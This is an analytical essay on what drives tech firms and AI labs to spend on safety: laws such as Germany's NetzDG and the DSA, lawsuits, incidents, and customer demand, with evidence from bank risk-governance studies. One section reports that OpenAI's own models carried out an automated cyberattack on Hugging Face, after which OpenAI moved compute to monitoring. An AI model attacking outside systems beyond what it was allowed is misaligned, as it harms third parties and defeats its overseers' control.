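In May 2017, after users broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg said the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it had. That autumn, while Congress was investigating Russian use of the platform during the 2016 election, Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018. Facebook later told the Senate that it had done so. Zuckerberg warned investors in November 2017 that the spending would significantly reduce profits.

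Advertisers probably didn't force this decision, since Facebook's revenue rose 47 percent in 2017. Congress hadn't passed a new law, though fear of one is a likely motive. Facebook had just learned how Russian accounts had used its platform, which could also explain the hiring.

Germany offers a cleaner test because its Network Enforcement Act applied only there. From January 2018, large platforms had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2019 that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, and called this practical evidence that legislation can work. Facebook had about 7,500 moderators worldwide in early 2018, so a sixth would be 1,250. Germany had roughly 1.5 percent of Facebook's users, so a proportional share of moderators would have been about 110.

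The law can't explain all of that difference. Facebook's contractor in Berlin already employed several hundred moderators before the law passed, and some of them reviewed posts in other languages. But German ministers had been threatening legislation since 2015, so Facebook may have hired early because it expected a law.

The law also gave Facebook a reason to keep the number of official complaints low. In the first half of 2018, it counted complaints under the law about only 1,704 pieces of content, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000. Facebook's complaint form was harder to find than its ordinary reporting button. In 2019, Germany fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting.

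### European and British rules since 2023

The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a platform's worldwide turnover, and Britain's Online Safety Act allows up to 10 percent. If higher penalties lead companies to hire more protective staff, that hiring should have risen at the platforms these laws cover.

Some hiring did follow laws, at least for a while. When the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, Meta said that more than 1,000 people were working on its response. Many were probably engineers and lawyers on temporary assignment, and Meta had just finished cutting 21,000 jobs.

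TikTok, by contrast, cut its EU moderators by 41 percent between late 2024 and the first half of 2026. In August 2025, weeks after the British law's main child-safety duties took effect, it also put hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in Britain at risk. It said it was moving work to other European offices and relying more on AI. Even a law with very large fines therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more hiring.

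One reason is that neither law sets a minimum number of moderators. The European law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks, pay for outside audits and maintain a compliance department independent of their business operations. A platform can meet some of these duties by hiring lawyers and auditors while it replaces moderators with software.

Weak enforcement is another possible reason. The European Commission didn't issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. The case concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it gave platforms little new reason to hire moderators.

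### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum in August 2026, days into a trial over claims that it had hidden evidence that Facebook and Instagram were addictive to children. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, put the amount at $17 billion. Reports differ slightly on the maximum. Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) takes its figure from a court filing, while the figure in News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

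California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the promised reforms mattered far more than the money. According to *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026), Meta agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., stop showing them "likes", and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Engineers can build most of these features once, so the settlement could reduce harm a good deal without leading Meta to hire many moderators.

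The payment is more than three times the $5 billion Meta spent on safety and security in 2023. But it covers past conduct, so it changes the value of future protection only if Meta expects to pay again. If Meta expected a similar bill once every ten years, the expected cost would be $1.7 billion a year. Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent limit would then justify spending at most about $630 million a year on prevention, or 13 percent of the 2023 budget. Even a record settlement may therefore justify only a modest increase in spending, though Meta could also lose revenue from the restrictions on young users.

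Lawsuits of this kind can also discourage firms from doing internal research into harm. The states accused Meta of knowing about the harm and hiding its findings. A firm that expects a court to read its internal research has a reason to fix the problems its researchers find, but also to employ fewer researchers.

### AI labs after lawsuits and incidents

The first widely reported lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot was against Character.AI, a company that offers role-playing characters. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued in October. On the day the case became public, Character.AI said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months, after the death but before the lawsuit. The company may have been responding to the death, to legal risk or to its own growth.

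OpenAI responded to a similar lawsuit mainly by changing its product. The parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in August 2025, and it introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In December, Sam Altman advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, mentioning the models' effects on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. Anthropic was already looking for a safeguards analyst for user well-being in June 2025, before the lawsuit against OpenAI, so firms sometimes start hiring for such work before they face a claim themselves.

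The incidents of 2026 allow closer dating:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 July | Anthropic advertises four enforcement-analyst jobs |
| 15 July | Axios publishes its count of misuse-prevention openings at Anthropic |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an unusually automated cyberattack |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its own models carried out the attack |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents |
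| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models |

The Anthropic recruitment that Axios described can't have been a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, which came six days later. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that even Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it went to the police. Anthropic may have wanted more analysts because its models were becoming more capable or because it had more customers to monitor. It may also have been preparing for August 2026, when the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models.

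OpenAI's clearest response was to shift computing power. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the interview. OpenAI also began monitoring all training runs, having previously monitored only deployed models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for employees to report safety problems internally.

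The new share is much larger than the 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power that the Superalignment team reportedly received. The comparison is imperfect, because that team did long-term research and the new share also covers everyday monitoring. Most of the response would not show up in job postings.

The signs of extra hiring are weaker. In September, OpenAI was advertising for an agent-safety researcher to study real incidents, but it may have planned the job before July. The company also split up its Preparedness team in the same month it disclosed the attack, so public pressure didn't lead it to build a larger separate safety department.

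*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the growing risks from models with more powerful hacking abilities. This is the second explanation in the hiring example, in which a firm learns that its product is more dangerous than it thought. But employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its models during training, according to a New York Times report relayed by *Media Monitor*. If so, executives already had at least some of the information, and what changed in July were the consequences of ignoring it.

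Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Executives at a large company hear many warnings, and a break-in is more convincing than a colleague's concern. OpenAI said it recognised the need to move faster and had held back models that didn't meet its safety standards. Still, the order of events fits a firm that pays for protection mainly when outsiders can see the harm.

Competition limited how far OpenAI would go. Chen said the company would not let itself fall far behind the frontier, even though several rivals had called for slower development. In models of an AI race, a firm that has just had an accident still loses if it alone slows down, so an incident can lead to better monitoring without removing the pressure to release its next system quickly.

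The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, the boards of companies with the most capable models should make sure that the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The companies should also not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about such risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

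The code sets no minimum for any of these resources. OpenAI could cite its shift of computing power as evidence that it complies, but a regulator would have to judge whether 5 percent was appropriate without knowing how much harm another 5 percent would prevent. The code does give regulators grounds to ask about computing power, which labs otherwise rarely disclose by team.

### Evidence from banks

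Nobody has yet tested whether AI labs with stronger safety departments have fewer accidents. The closest measured evidence comes from American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) studied the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies. Traders at these companies earned bonuses for taking risks that risk managers were supposed to limit, a problem familiar to safety researchers.

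They scored each bank on how much authority its risk managers had. The score depended partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Their shares did somewhat better, though this result was weak. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between cautious and reckless banks. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the stock market's worst 5 percent of days. When a bank's score rose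 by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower.

For example, if the average bank lost 4 percent on such days and the standard deviation between banks was one percentage point, a bank that strengthened its risk management by one standard deviation would lose about 3.4 percent. This is a substantial effect for a change in one executive's standing and a board committee's habits.

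Stronger risk controls may not have caused all of the reduction in risk. A new chief executive who disliked risk might both promote the risk officer and sell risky assets, and the promotion would then seem to have caused a reduction that came from the sale. A bank that expects trouble may also strengthen its controls, which would hide some of their benefit. Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method that relies on each bank's earlier history to reduce both problems, and the result held. The method assumes that conditions three or more years ago affect current risk only through the factors in the model.

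*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, as published in the Journal of Finance, extends the data to 1995–2010 and again finds that banks with stronger risk controls had lower tail risk, along with a higher return on assets, according to its abstract. So strong risk managers don't seem to have cost shareholders money. This counts against the claim that markets ensure enough protection, because many banks apparently had weaker controls than would have served their owners.

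Other results suggest that a formal structure isn't enough. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that many large banks had created risk committees before a 2010 law required them, and that creating one didn't reduce risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because it may be meant to help a bank take the risks it intends to take. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators intervened, found that performance improved at banks whose boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

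The bank studies support giving someone authority rather than just creating another department. They also suggest that comparing the head of safety's rank and pay with those of the executives who launch products would be a better measure for AI labs than headcount. OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, which put its head of safety under a vice-president who also runs research, might lower its score on this measure. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and others showing that mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when their risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

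However, these studies measure losses to a bank's shareholders. Millions of people also lost their jobs or homes in the crisis, and even a bank that managed its own risk perfectly would have had little reason to prevent that. A powerful safety chief at an AI lab might likewise protect the company well but do much less to protect people outside it.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a December 2025 interview with Wired that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. If that is right, a lab can fund safety work from the extra sales without waiting for a law or an accident.

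Anthropic's customers are large enough to insist on safety if they want it. Fried reports from the company's prospectus that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was roughly $33 billion, so those five paid an average of about $1.65 billion each. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic far more than employing a large safety team. Many customers pay by usage, so they can leave quickly.

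Some evidence suggests that businesses prefer Anthropic. It overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But Anthropic also had a popular coding tool, and the figures don't show how many customers chose it for safety. The same article describes customers worried mainly about cost, including one that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The head of one company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

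Even customers who pay for safety may be paying for their own. A bank that uses Claude will pay to keep its data private and to stop an agent from deleting its files. It will also pay to protect third parties, for example by stopping its agent from breaking into another company's computers, but only because the victim could sue the bank.

A bank that uses Claude gains almost nothing when Anthropic stops somebody else from using it to run a scam or make a weapon. Suppose a safeguard against such misuse costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of harm to the public, including $10,000 to each of 2,000 large customers. Those customers together would pay at most $20 million for it, so customer demand wouldn't cover the cost. Each would also prefer to let the others pay, since the safeguard protects everyone.

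Some customers want fewer safeguards for other people. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections.

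Anthropic accepted that risk to protect people who mostly weren't its customers. A firm interested only in the next contract would probably not have done so. Anthropic may have hoped to gain the trust of employees and other buyers, but the dispute shows that a commitment to safety can lose a lab business as well as attract it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also told investors its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

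Monitoring for misuse can put off customers too. Mowshowitz mentions problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model while discussing the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that keeps records of conversations can search them later for signs of an attack, but a business with confidential files may prefer a supplier that deletes its data immediately. In that case, keeping the customer's data confidential conflicts with protecting the people an attack could harm.

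The prospectus also contains evidence of competitive pressure. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list risks partly to avoid lawsuits from disappointed investors, so such a warning doesn't show how likely the problem is. They also have a reason to reassure buyers of their shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow development unless the whole industry does.

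Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This allows them to spend more on protecting third parties than customers will pay for. The requirement doesn't specify how much more, and investors who want faster growth will press them to spend less.

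The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the section includes little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. American securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so the omission isn't evidence that Anthropic ignores other harm. But investors therefore learn about harm to other people mainly when it could lead to a lawsuit, regulation or the loss of a customer for the company.

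Insurance premiums could make the company bear more of the cost of that harm, but Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage in the worst cases. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to pay for almost any ordinary accident. But a pandemic started with a model's help could cost many times as much, and customer contracts are unlikely to cover the rest.
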